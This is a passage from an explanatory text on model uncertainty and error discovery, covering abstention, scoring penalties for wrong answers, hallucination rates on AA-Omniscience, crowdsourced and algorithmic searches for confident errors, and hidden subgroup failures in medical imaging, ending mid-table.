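Suppose the predictions of ten models average to a 50% chance that a pupil will fail. If all ten predict 50%, the average entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If five predict 0% and five predict 100%, the average entropy is zero and the disagreement is 1 bit. More records of similar pupils would probably help in the second case, where the existing data are compatible with opposite predictions. They wouldn't help in the first case if half of similar pupils pass.

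This comparison can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from noisy labels, because conflicting labels also push each model's prediction towards 50%. Asking several experts to relabel the same cases can help.

| Cause | Predictions of several models | New labels from experts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | Each model is unsure | Experts disagree or can't tell | Obtain more information about the case |
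| Thin data | Models contradict one another | Experts agree with the recorded label | Collect more cases of this type |
| Noisy labels | Each model is unsure | Experts agree on a different label | Correct the labels and retrain |

Suppose the school reviews the 86 wrong predictions among Model A's unsure cases and finds that 20 pupils had the wrong result on record, 26 belong to types with very few records, and 40 have records just like those of pupils with the opposite result. Correcting the 20 labels appears to raise accuracy from 90% to 92% without any change to the model. But checking only the apparent errors can never lower the measured accuracy, so the school should also review the 214 unsure predictions that counted as correct, since a mistaken label could make a wrong prediction count as correct.

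The signs in the table are imperfect. When Toure and Stephens deliberately corrupted training labels, the usual measure of disagreement between predictions rose, though it should have stayed the same. Their own version of the measure was less sensitive to the corrupted labels when they trained the whole network from scratch, but both versions did much worse when they started with a network already trained on other images.

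Their version also shows which class the models' predictions differ on. For each class, it divides the variance of the predicted probabilities by twice their mean. If the predicted probabilities of a serious eye disease have a standard deviation of 0.02, the result is 0.01 when their mean is 0.02 but only 0.0004 when their mean is 0.5. The same variation therefore counts 25 times as much at the lower mean, where a missed case would otherwise go unnoticed.

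Toure and Stephens compared two ways of deciding when a model should refer a patient instead of answering, using 39,970 photographs of the retina from people screened for diabetic eye disease. One used the uncertainty about the grades that need treatment, and the other used overall disagreement. The rate at which the model labelled serious cases as safe was 34.7% lower with the first method, averaged over different shares of cases answered.

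A model's error on the cases it answers doesn't show whether it declines the others for a good reason. In *CHASE*, Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) simulated videos of pairs of tiny fluid-filled sacs that may or may not be joined by a thin neck. Because they built the simulator, they could mark the videos that didn't contain enough evidence for anyone to tell whether the sacs were joined. They then measured the share of declined videos that were ambiguous in this way.

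The researchers trained two systems with those ambiguity marks and had each one answer 80% of the videos. The systems had nearly the same error on the videos they answered, but they differed in which videos they declined. One system compared how well "joined" and "separate" explained each video, and the share of its declined videos that were truly ambiguous was 28.3 percentage points higher. The other system declined many videos that contained enough evidence, so a laboratory using it might record new videos when it needed a better model instead. There is much less evidence from outside the simulator, because the researchers tried the method on only 11 real cases.

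### Penalties for wrong answers

How developers train and test a language model influences whether it declines to answer at all. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep guessing partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, which is never less than the zero points for declining.

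Models A and B both score 90% on such a test if they answer everything. If they decline their unsure cases, Model A scores 68.6% and Model B scores 87%. A developer who cares only about the score would therefore stop Model A from declining, although this adds 86 wrong answers.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost k points and declining earn 0. An answer that is right with probability p is worth p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if

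k < p / (1 − p)

To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some level t, the test should therefore set the penalty at

k = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With no penalty, t is zero and guessing never scores lower than declining to answer.

*SIEVES* uses a score of the same form. For Models A and B at their original thresholds, the totals are 686 − 14k and 870 − 80k. Model B scores higher when the penalty k is 1, by 790 to 672, but Model A scores higher when k is 9, by 560 to 150. Their scores are equal when k is about 2.8, which corresponds to a t of 74%. Which model is better therefore depends on how heavily wrong answers count, and a test makes this explicit by stating its penalty.

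The rule works only if the model is well calibrated. With k set at 9, a model with 92% confidence will answer, but if only 70% of its answers at that confidence level are correct, it loses 2 points per answer on average. A penalty therefore tests both a model's accuracy and its calibration.

Kalai and colleagues want the tests that dominate public rankings to improve their scoring, because they doubt that adding tests for false statements would outweigh the incentive to guess on all the existing ones. They seem right as long as developers compete mainly on accuracy.

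### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one of the extra tests, a set of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. The penalty for a wrong answer is thus 1 point, so answering raises the expected score when a model is more than 50% likely to be right.

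The firm also reports a "hallucination rate". This is the share of questions the model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

*AA-Omniscience* reports that when models lacked the right answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort guessed 81% of the time, and xAI's Grok 4 guessed 64% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku usually declined to answer, guessing 26% of the time.

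These rates do not measure how often a user will receive a wrong answer, because they leave out the questions the model got right. The table below adds each model's accuracy. Its last three columns are calculated from the accuracy and the hallucination rate, assuming that each model either declined or gave a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Declined | Wrong, share of answers given |
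|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% | 58% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but their hallucination rates show that GPT-5 guessed more. Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three. Yet when it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than the others, because it had the correct answer to far fewer questions.

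A model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model improves. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, gets 20% wrong and declines 40%. Its rate is 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to half the questions it used to decline, it gets 60% right, still gets 20% wrong and declines 20%, so its rate rises to 20/40, or 50%.

In a set of 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a main score of 43, which implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of around 73%. It still came within a point of the best main score, because that score gives credit for correct answers. If each wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, its score would be well below zero, the score of a model that declined every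 question.

Scores from different dates may also not be comparable. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed.

Readers can't reliably spot a guess from its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often be misled.

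### Questions that lack needed information

Some questions have no correct answer until the user supplies a missing detail. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that did not make clear what they referred to. Of the models' 471 attempted answers, only 27 first stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context.

In *BoardSafety*, Yang, Wang and Liu (2026) tested this problem in a setting where a wrong answer could damage equipment. Each of their 298 scenarios describes a plan for using a development board, a small circuit board for building electronic devices. The model must call the plan safe or unsafe, or say that it lacks enough information. For example, a 9-volt supply is safe for the Arduino Due but exceeds the limit for the Arduino MKR WiFi 1010. In 41 scenarios, the researchers left out a value the model would need to judge the plan.

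In one experiment, six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, recognized only 0% to 19.5% of the scenarios that lacked information, even when given the manufacturer's rules and told to reason in steps. All six failed on the same 27 scenarios, 26 of which lacked information.

The best model, Gemma-3-12B, had an overall accuracy of 69.1%. It was right on 77% of the scenarios that contained enough information, but on only 8 of the 41 that didn't. Those 41 scenarios are 14% of the test but account for 36% of the model's errors.

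Larger models may do much better, and the researchers switched off the extended reasoning that some of the six models can use. The accuracy figure also counts all wrong verdicts equally. If the supply voltage is missing, a verdict of "unsafe" wastes some of the user's time, while a verdict of "safe" could lead the user to destroy the board.

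## Experiments that search for confident errors

Raising the confidence threshold sends more cases to a person, but errors above the threshold still get through. Someone has to search the model's most confident predictions to find out what those errors look like.

Checking random cases is a slow way to find confident errors. In the earlier hate-speech example from Attenberg and colleagues, staff have to read about 20,000 random pages, on average, to find one hateful page that the filter missed. There is a 37% chance that 20,000 random pages include no missed page, and staff would have to read about 60,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. If the filter were confident about only a quarter of the pages it missed, finding one confident miss would take 80,000 pages on average. Reading only the pages the filter passed would hardly help, because it passes about 95% of all pages.

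### Paying people to beat the filter

Attenberg and colleagues built a system called Beat the Machine, which paid people to submit web pages that a filter would misclassify. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had trusted people judge the submissions.

The first design paid workers one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page the filter got wrong. It worked poorly because they had to wait minutes or hours for a judge's verdict, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well.

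The second design immediately showed workers the filter's classification and gave them provisional points, which they could exchange for money after a judge confirmed the error. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, since these are much easier to find than hateful pages it has missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the filter was wrong about all of them.

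The researchers therefore split the work into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the filter passed and one for harmless pages that it flagged. In the first task, the system could immediately reject any page the filter had clearly flagged.

The final design also tied the payment to the filter's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for an error made with nearly 100% confidence and proportionally less for one made with 75% confidence. They also got a small bonus for a page that the filter classified correctly but with low confidence.

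The researchers tested the system on a hate-speech filter and an adult-content filter. For comparison, they divided the confidence scale into bands of equal width and checked the same number of random pages from each band. This method finds more errors than plain random sampling because it includes more of the pages the filter is unsure about.

| Filter | Errors among pages sampled by confidence | Errors among pages workers submitted |
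|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the filter had passed an offensive page with 100% confidence. In most of the errors found by sampling, the filter's score was close to the cutoff.

The percentages don't show which method takes less work. A worker could try many pages, see how the filter classified each, and submit only the promising ones. The 27% excludes pages the worker tried and dropped, while the 9% includes every page in the sample.

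To test whether the errors had anything in common, Attenberg and colleagues used the pages workers had found to train a new model to distinguish offensive pages the filter had missed from harmless pages it had flagged. The new model did well on pages held out of its training, which they take as evidence that the filter failed on whole kinds of pages and not just on isolated ones. It did poorly on the errors found by sampling, so the workers' search and sampling seem to find different errors.

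This evidence is weaker than it looks. The filter was wrong about every page in the workers' set, so a model that learned to reverse the filter's classifications would also do well on it. A worker who found one kind of page that the filter misclassified also had good reason to look for more of that kind.

A search like this can prove that a failure exists, but it can't estimate how common it is. The 27% depends on the workers' skill and pay as well as on the filter. It would rise if the workers got better at the game, even with the same filter.

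Sampling by confidence can give an estimate of the overall error rate, because the evaluator knows how likely each page was to enter the sample. Suppose 99% of pages are in a confident band with an error rate of 1%, and the other 1% are in an unsure band with an error rate of 40%. If staff check 100 pages from each band, they will find errors in about 20.5% of the 200. Weighting each band by its share of all pages gives 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 1.4%. The errors the workers found can't be weighted this way, because nobody knows how likely a worker was to come across each page.

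### Letting an algorithm choose what to check

Beat the Machine leaves the whole search to people. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which an algorithm chooses the cases and a person only supplies the true label for each one. The method needs no access to the model's training data or inner workings.

The researchers left gaps in the training data to make sure there were confident errors to find. For example, they trained a model to tell cats from dogs using only black dogs and cats that weren't black. The model could separate the two by colour alone, and it classified white dogs as cats with high confidence. In each of their four datasets, the researchers searched for one serious kind of error.

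| Data | Cases | Missing from the training data | Error searched for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of cats and dogs | 25,000 | Black cats and all dogs that aren't black | Dog labelled as cat |
| Sentences about films | 10,000 | Some groups of negative sentences | Negative labelled as positive |
| Subjective and objective sentences | 10,000 | Some groups of sentences | Subjective labelled as objective |
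| Amazon reviews | 50,000 | Reviews of books | Negative labelled as positive |

Unlike the other datasets, the Amazon data have a natural difference between the training and test text. The researchers trained the model on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books.

The search starts with all the test cases that the model puts in the relevant class (cats, in the photographs) with a confidence above 0.65. The algorithm then sorts these cases into groups, each with a description such as "contains feature A and lacks feature B". It looks for groups whose members have similar features and similar confidence, and whose descriptions are short.

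Next, a bandit algorithm decides which group to check. Bandit algorithms take their name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and divide a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs. This one first checks a case from every group. After that, it always picks the group with the highest score. Leaving aside an adjustment for older checks, the score is

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln T / n)

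where T is the total number of checks so far and n is the number in that group. A confident error earns a reward of 1, minus a small charge for the person's time. The second term favours groups that the algorithm has rarely checked.

Suppose the algorithm has made 40 checks, 30 in one group and 10 in another. It found 12 errors in the first group, an average of 0.4 per check, and 2 in the second, an average of 0.2. Without the charge, the scores are 0.4 + 0.50 = 0.90 and 0.2 + 0.86 = 1.06, so the algorithm checks the second group next, even though it found more errors per check in the first.

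The algorithm needs this adjustment because each checked case leaves its group, so an average from when the group was full may be out of date once few cases are left. It multiplies each older result by the number of cases left in the group now, divided by the number left at the time of that check.

The researchers limited checks to 20% of the cases in the search. Checking that many cases at random would find about 20% of the confident errors on average.

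The grouping concentrated the errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the errors were spread across groups. Entropy is lower when more of the errors fall in a few groups, and it was 32% to 37% lower with the grouping than when they shuffled the cases at random among groups of the same sizes.

They judged the bandit by its regret, the reward it lost compared with always choosing the best group. It had the lowest regret on three datasets, but a standard bandit algorithm did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the photographs, the complete method also did better than checking images at random, checking the least confident cases first, or using either of two rules that picked the images least like the training data.

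Some of the groups were easy to interpret. One contained white chihuahuas, which the algorithm checked often until none were left. It made fewer checks on a group of white cats, which were in the training data and which the model mostly got right.

The method assumes that confident errors cluster in certain parts of the data and that the available features can distinguish those parts from the rest. If either assumption fails, the search does no better than checking at random. The second could fail for the students from the earlier interviews who fell ill or had computer trouble, because their activity logs might contain nothing that sets them apart.

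### What counts as a good find

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave every confident error the same reward, apart from a deduction for checking it. Bansal and Weld objected that this rewards the tenth error on a white chihuahua as much as the first error of a completely new kind. They also objected that it rewards five errors from one small part of a blind spot as much as five that show how far it extends, and an error on a very rare kind of case as much as one on a common kind. On their version of the photographs, the first five errors found by an ideal bandit algorithm were mostly similar images of tabby cats near a cage.

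They proposed scoring the errors found by how well they represent all the test cases in the search:

coverage score = sum over all test cases x of c(x) × s(x)

Here c(x) is the model's confidence in its prediction for case x, and s(x) is the similarity between x and the nearest confident error found so far. Similarity is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A second chihuahua adds little to the score because the first already represents most of the cases around it.

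Their search estimates the chance that each unchecked case is an error, multiplies it by the amount that error would add to the score, and checks the case with the highest product. The estimates start from the model's confidence and change as checks in each cluster of cases turn up errors or correct predictions.

Bansal and Weld rebuilt the four datasets because the originals weren't available. Their search scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit, depending on the dataset. On average, it reached 60.9% of the score of a similar search that was given the locations of all the errors. Bansal and Weld acknowledge that the comparison with the bandit favours their method, because the bandit wasn't designed to maximize this score.

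They also reported doing better than the "most uncertain" search, which starts with the cases above the threshold that have the lowest confidence. But when Maurer and Bennette repeated the comparison, the "most uncertain" search scored higher on all four datasets. They ran each search on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 test cases, with 100 checks per sample. The earlier experiment used test sets of up to 5,000 cases, which may explain some of the disagreement.

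Maurer and Bennette attribute the result to a flaw in the coverage score. The formula uses the confidence of the surrounding test cases and leaves out that of the error itself. An error with 66% confidence can therefore score highly if it lies near many cases with 99% confidence. The score also rises with the number of errors found, so checking the least confident cases, which finds the most errors, can score well even when few of those errors are very confident.

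Their other objection, which came up earlier, is that some confident errors are to be expected even from a calibrated model. They therefore proposed a score meant to direct the search towards overconfidence:

new score = sum over errors found of ln(1/(1 − c)) − average distance from a test case to the nearest error found

Here c is the model's confidence in the wrong prediction. If the model is calibrated, a person would have to check 1/(1 − c) predictions at that confidence, on average, to find one error. The logarithm keeps the search from using all its checks on extremely rare errors. An error scores 1.05 at 65% confidence, 2.30 at 90% and 4.61 at 99%. The second term penalizes leaving parts of the data far from any error found.

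If we ignore the distance term, the best place to look for errors in a calibrated model is just above the confidence threshold, not among the most confident predictions. A prediction made with confidence c has a 1 − c chance of being wrong, so the expected reward from checking it is (1 − c) × ln(1/(1 − c)). This is 0.37 at 65% confidence, 0.23 at 90% and 0.05 at 99%. The search moves to more confident predictions only when its checks suggest that the model is wrong there more often than its confidence implies.

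The three scores can rank the same sets of errors very differently, as an invented example shows. One search finds five nearly identical errors that the model made with 95% confidence, and these closely resemble 50 test cases. Another finds five different errors made with 70% confidence, which together resemble 500 test cases. The model's average confidence on the test cases is 90%. The average distance from a test case to the nearest error found is 2 for the first search and 0.5 for the second.

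| Score | Five similar errors | Five different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors (Lakkaraju and colleagues) | 5 | 5 |
| Coverage (Bansal and Weld) | 45 | 450 |
| Confidence and distance (Maurer and Bennette) | 13.0 | 5.5 |

A developer who wants to warn users about the model's weaknesses would learn more from the five different errors, while one who wants to know whether to trust 95% confidence would learn more from the five similar ones. The last score also depends on the units of distance, since doubling every distance doubles the penalty but leaves the rewards unchanged.

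Maurer and Bennette compared the searches by the ratio of errors found to errors expected from the model's confidence. On the two sets of film sentences, all four searches did about equally well, because the models were most overconfident just above the threshold, where the simple search starts. On the Amazon reviews and the photographs, the models were most overconfident at higher confidence, and the new search typically had the highest ratio. For the photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times those of the bandit and the simple search.

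The new method was likely to do well on this measure, which suits its aim. But an evaluator doesn't know beforehand where a model is overconfident, and the new search performed well in both situations. Checking the least confident cases first is an easy alternative, but it can use up all the checks before reaching the predictions people trust most.

### Combining people and algorithms

An algorithm can choose only from the test cases it has, while people can think of new ones. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combines the two approaches. Its method first approximates the model's confident predictions with short rules, such as "a review that contains 'best' and doesn't contain 'bad' is positive". It then shows a worker a rule and a case that fits it. If the model is wrong about the case, the worker reports the error. Otherwise, the worker tries to rewrite the text so that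 the correct label changes but the rule still applies.

In tests, the method earned 67.5% more reward than the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues on film reviews, 32.1% more on food reviews and 68.5% more on text messages, after subtracting the cost of the workers' actions. Many of the errors came from texts the workers had rewritten, and many came from the original test cases.

The rules helped a lot on two of the three datasets but made little difference on the film reviews, where they described the model's confident predictions poorly. The method also used a bandit algorithm to choose which rule to show next, but choosing at random worked about as well.

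A rewritten text can prove that the model makes a certain error, but such texts may never occur in practice. If a worker changes "the best film of the year" to "the best cure for insomnia" in a review, the model may well classify the review as positive. The developer can't tell from this example whether one review in a hundred or one in a million uses "best" this way.

Creating new examples is harder with photographs. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, instead compared the model's interpretation of each image with people's descriptions of it. They trained a model on images of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on those three classes plus airplanes, giraffes and clocks. The model misclassified every image of an airplane, giraffe or clock, with an average confidence of 78.5%.

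For each test image, the researchers made two lists of the most similar images, one based on the model's features and one based on the words in captions by five people. They treated the prediction as suspect if the lists differed greatly. They then used the captions to label the 100 most suspect images, added these to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process.

The model's overall accuracy rose from 46% to 82% by the tenth round. It also became less confident in its remaining errors on the missing classes, so a confidence threshold could catch more of them.

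Han and colleagues report finding more confident errors than either the bandit or the coverage search for the same number of selected images. But their method needs captions for all 1,000 test images in each round, while the other two need human input only for the images they select. With a caption for every image, an evaluator would have little need for a search, because they could look for predictions that contradict the captions, such as "bird" for an image that all five people called an airplane.

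They also describe a 2020 study by Liu et al. that made more use of each human answer. People named patterns among the confident errors, and the researchers trained a second classifier to find more cases that fit those patterns.

### A public contest to fool image models

In 2021, Google ran a contest called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) to find errors without planting any gaps. In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) wrote that they wanted ordinary, unaltered photographs that people can interpret reliably but many models confidently get wrong. Entrants searched the public Open Images collection and submitted images with labels such as "bird", "canoe" or "muffin". They scored points when human raters disagreed with the average prediction of several models.

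In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) studied 10,668 different pairs of image and label submitted by only ten people. They had dozens of raters judge whether each label was correct and compared the raters' answers with those of six Google models. They counted a pair as clear if at least 66% of its ratings agreed on whether the label was correct.

| Result | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
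|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous to people | 4,104 | 38.5% |
| Clear to people, all six models right | 1,784 | 16.7% |
| Clear to people, one to five models wrong | 4,070 | 38.2% |
| Clear to people, all six models wrong | 710 | 6.7% |

Among the pairs that were clear to people, 27.2% caused an error in none of the six models and 10.8% caused an error in all six. Raters most often attributed the errors shared by all six models to a similar shape, as when an object looks like a muffin but isn't one. They also often cited an unusual depiction or a misleading background.

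The results give the number of models that were wrong but don't separate the errors by confidence, so readers can't tell how many of the 710 errors were confident. They also don't show how common confident errors are, because the entrants chose images they expected to be difficult.

The ambiguous pairs are a problem for all these searches, which depend on each case having a clear right answer. Attenberg and colleagues assumed that nobody would dispute the right answer once they knew it, and the algorithmic searches rely on a person who always gives the true label. In the contest, even "bird" was ambiguous for 1,433 of 2,781 images. For one of those ambiguous images, 92% of American raters accepted the label, while 86% of Indian raters were unsure.

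The wording of the question also mattered. One group of raters judged whether the label applied to the image, and a second group later judged whether a machine's verdict was right. Of the image-label pairs that both groups rated, 35.8% changed category between clearly right, clearly wrong and ambiguous. Most moved into or out of the ambiguous category, and reversals between clearly right and clearly wrong were rare. An evaluator should therefore get several opinions on each apparent error and keep the disputed cases separate.

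The organizers also turned the submissions into a test set, which *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) presents as a benchmark. Researchers can use it to check whether a newer model still makes the older models' errors. But entrants chose the images to fool the older models, so a newer model could do well on the test set and still have different weaknesses.

### Searching for errors in language models

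Confident errors are sometimes so common in language models that an evaluator hardly needs a special search to find them. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no questions on 11 subjects and had it state its confidence. The model got 36.1% of them wrong. On 21.1% of all the questions, it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80%, so more than half of its errors were confident.

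Allowing the model to decline questions that lacked necessary information cut confident errors to 2.8% of all questions. The model then answered only 42.7% of the questions, but confident errors also fell as a share of its answers, from 21.1% to 6.6%. The questions were Okutomi's own collection, so the rates may be quite different on others.

When confident errors are rarer, a search needs some clue to where they are. One possible clue is that a small change to the question may alter a confident wrong answer more easily than a confident correct one. Okutomi added slight noise to the representations of questions inside three open models and measured how much the models' internal states changed. The changes did not differ clearly between 40 questions that gpt-4.1-mini had confidently answered correctly and 40 that it had confidently answered incorrectly.

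This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the errors came from gpt-4.1-mini and the internal states came from other models. A question that misleads one model may be easy for another. A direct test would use each model's own errors.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested three other clues on 456 questions that depend on a special definition of a word. The researchers gave the questions to the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash without the definitions. The clues were the model's stated confidence and two measures of how much its answers varied over ten attempts.

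Each clue's score is the chance that it would rank a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect clue would score 1. All three clues scored about 0.62. For common words that had been given a new meaning, the two measures of variation scored 0.557 and stated confidence scored 0.463, which is close to guessing.

Repeating a question therefore does little to expose an error when the model keeps applying the usual meaning of a word. The researchers found that the model's confidence was a good way to detect errors once they supplied the definition. A company that uses its own meanings for ordinary words could search for confident errors more efficiently by testing questions that contain those words, with and without the definitions.

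Other researchers use language models to describe errors after finding them. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) tests a system that looks for new types of error in conversations with chatbots and has a language model define each new type. The researchers treated 25% to 75% of the error types as unknown to see whether the system could discover them. As with a planted gap, they already had the correct answers to compare with the system's.

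### How planted gaps differ from natural ones

Most of these searches used planted gaps because researchers who remove a known group of cases can check whether a search finds the resulting errors. With natural gaps, they usually don't know what the search has missed.

Planting gaps in the training data can make a search method look better than it is. Removing all the white dogs from the data creates errors that cluster together and share a visible feature, and Lakkaraju and colleagues' method assumes both. The experiment can show that the method works when these assumptions hold, but not how often they hold. Planting gaps also affects the number of errors. Vandenhof and Law removed a cluster of training cases to ensure that there would be enough confident errors to find.

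*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. In its method, a person or a language model looks at a confident error, suggests what caused it and writes new training examples to correct it. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang first tried the method on a small neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They created gaps in its training data by removing reviews that contained certain positive or negative words.

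Before and after adding the new examples, they counted the errors the model made with at least 65% confidence on reviews that a program had altered to fool it.

| Training reviews | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 | 1,725 | 784 | 55% |
| 2,500 chosen at random | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31% |
| Without certain positive words | 4,607 | 1,201 | 74% |
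| Without certain negative words | 4,394 | 845 | 81% |
| Without certain words of both kinds | 9,231 | 2,331 | 75% |

The main study planted no gaps and used two larger language models, BERT and Llama 2 7B, on three tasks. Confident errors fell by an average of 23% when a language model suggested the causes and wrote the examples, and by 22% when people did. In one test, people's examples increased the number of confident errors by 5%, apparently because some of the people hadn't understood the task. Overall accuracy changed little in either study.

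The drop from about 75% to about 23% exaggerates the difference between planted and natural gaps. In the first study, the researchers knew which words they had removed and wrote exact descriptions of the problem. The small network also improved by 55% when it had no planted gap, so the type of model probably accounts for much of the difference. Both studies counted errors on altered text, so neither measures how many confident errors the models would make on ordinary text.

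Of the four datasets that several of these searches share, only the Amazon reviews have a natural gap, so comparing the datasets can't separate the effect of planting a gap from their other differences. Models were most overconfident at high confidence on the Amazon reviews, and just above the threshold on the film sentences, which have planted gaps. The photographs also have a planted gap, but their results were more like those for the Amazon reviews.

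Planted gaps probably imitate fairly well what happens when developers leave out a whole recognizable kind of case, such as book reviews or white dogs, but they don't closely resemble the errors in the image contest, which had several overlapping causes and often involved disputed labels. Many failures in naturally occurring subgroups may lack a single visible feature that an algorithm could use to group them. A search that can't find a planted gap is unlikely to help much with a real model, but success with planted gaps doesn't show what share of a real model's confident errors the search would find.

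## Subgroup analyses of benchmark and hospital data

In hospital data, a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different from one another, and a model may recognize some kinds much better than others. If the test data record only whether each patient has cancer, the accuracy figure won't show the difference. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

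They describe three ways to look for unrecorded subgroups. An expert can list the likely ones in advance and label the test cases, which misses any subgroup the expert doesn't think of. An expert can instead look through the model's errors for something they have in common, which takes less work but can easily miss a rare subgroup. Or an algorithm can sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. This works only if the model's features separate the subgroup from other cases, and someone still has to work out what the cases in a cluster with a high error rate share.

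### Subgroups that experts labelled

The researchers used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 narrow classes that are grouped by fives into 20 broad ones. They trained a network to recognize only the broad classes, then measured its accuracy on each narrow one. Accuracy on the worst narrow class could be more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on its broad class. To see how much of this variation was chance, they shuffled the images at random among the five narrow classes within each broad one. This reduced the variance between narrow classes by 66% on average, so most of the original variance came from real differences between kinds of image.

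The researchers then removed 75% of the mountain pictures from the training data. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 71%, but accuracy on the broad class that contains them fell only from 87% to 82%. The 19-point loss on mountains lowers the average over all 100 classes by about 0.2 points, which few evaluators would notice.

The medical results cover three collections of X-rays and also appear in a shorter 2019 version by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues. The table gives recall for one collection and the area under the ROC curve for the other two. That area is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

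| X-rays | Model looks for | Overall result | Results for subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hips | Fracture | 98.1% recall | Subtle fractures 90.0%, cervical fractures 91.1% |
| MURA (bones and joints) | Any abnormality | 0.91 | Metal hardware 0.98, degenerative joint disease 0.76 |
| CXR14 (chests) | Collapsed lung | 0.87 | With a chest drain 0.94, without a drain 0.77 |

The exact hip figures are doubtful. The paper counts 38 subtle fractures, and no whole number out of 38 gives 90.0%.

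In MURA, the model did worst on degenerative joint disease. This subgroup accounted for 43% of the abnormal cases, but a radiologist's review found that the original labels marked only 60% of its cases as abnormal. The researchers doubt that the model's weakness here would do much harm, because degenerative disease is seldom urgent.

The chest result is more worrying because the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, which doctors insert only after diagnosing the collapse. The drain is therefore the same kind of misleading cue as the chest tube in the experiments of Jones and colleagues. A radiologist discovered the problem by reviewing the model's errors and noticing how many missed cases had no drain.

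Precision was 90% for patients with drains and 60% for those without, but the gap exaggerates the model's weakness because precision also falls when cases are rarer. Even if recall were equal and the same false alarms were counted for both subgroups, precision without drains would be only 69%. The area under the ROC curve is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common the cases are.

Once developers know about a misleading cue, they can remove it. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, a later study, left out every image with a drain and reported areas under the curve above 0.94 for two systems. These results aren't directly comparable with 0.77 because the images were different, but they show that a model can detect collapsed lungs well when the images contain no drains.

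### Clusters in a model's features

A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and bases its prediction on them. Images that the network treats alike have similar features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore ran a simple clustering algorithm on the features of the collapsed-lung images and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A doctor comparing the two clusters would probably spot the difference. The method failed on MURA because each known subgroup made up almost the same share of both clusters.

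In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a method called GEORGE. They reasoned that if two subgroups had identical features, the network would have to treat them identically. A subgroup with a much higher error rate must therefore have different features, and a clustering algorithm can look for that difference.

GEORGE trains an ordinary model, compresses its features into fewer dimensions and clusters the cases within each class. It chooses the number of clusters automatically and splits them further to catch small ones. It uses the accuracy on the worst cluster to estimate the accuracy on the worst subgroup. The researchers checked this estimate on data with known subgroups, but hid the subgroup labels from the method.

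| Data | Difficult subgroup | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst true subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
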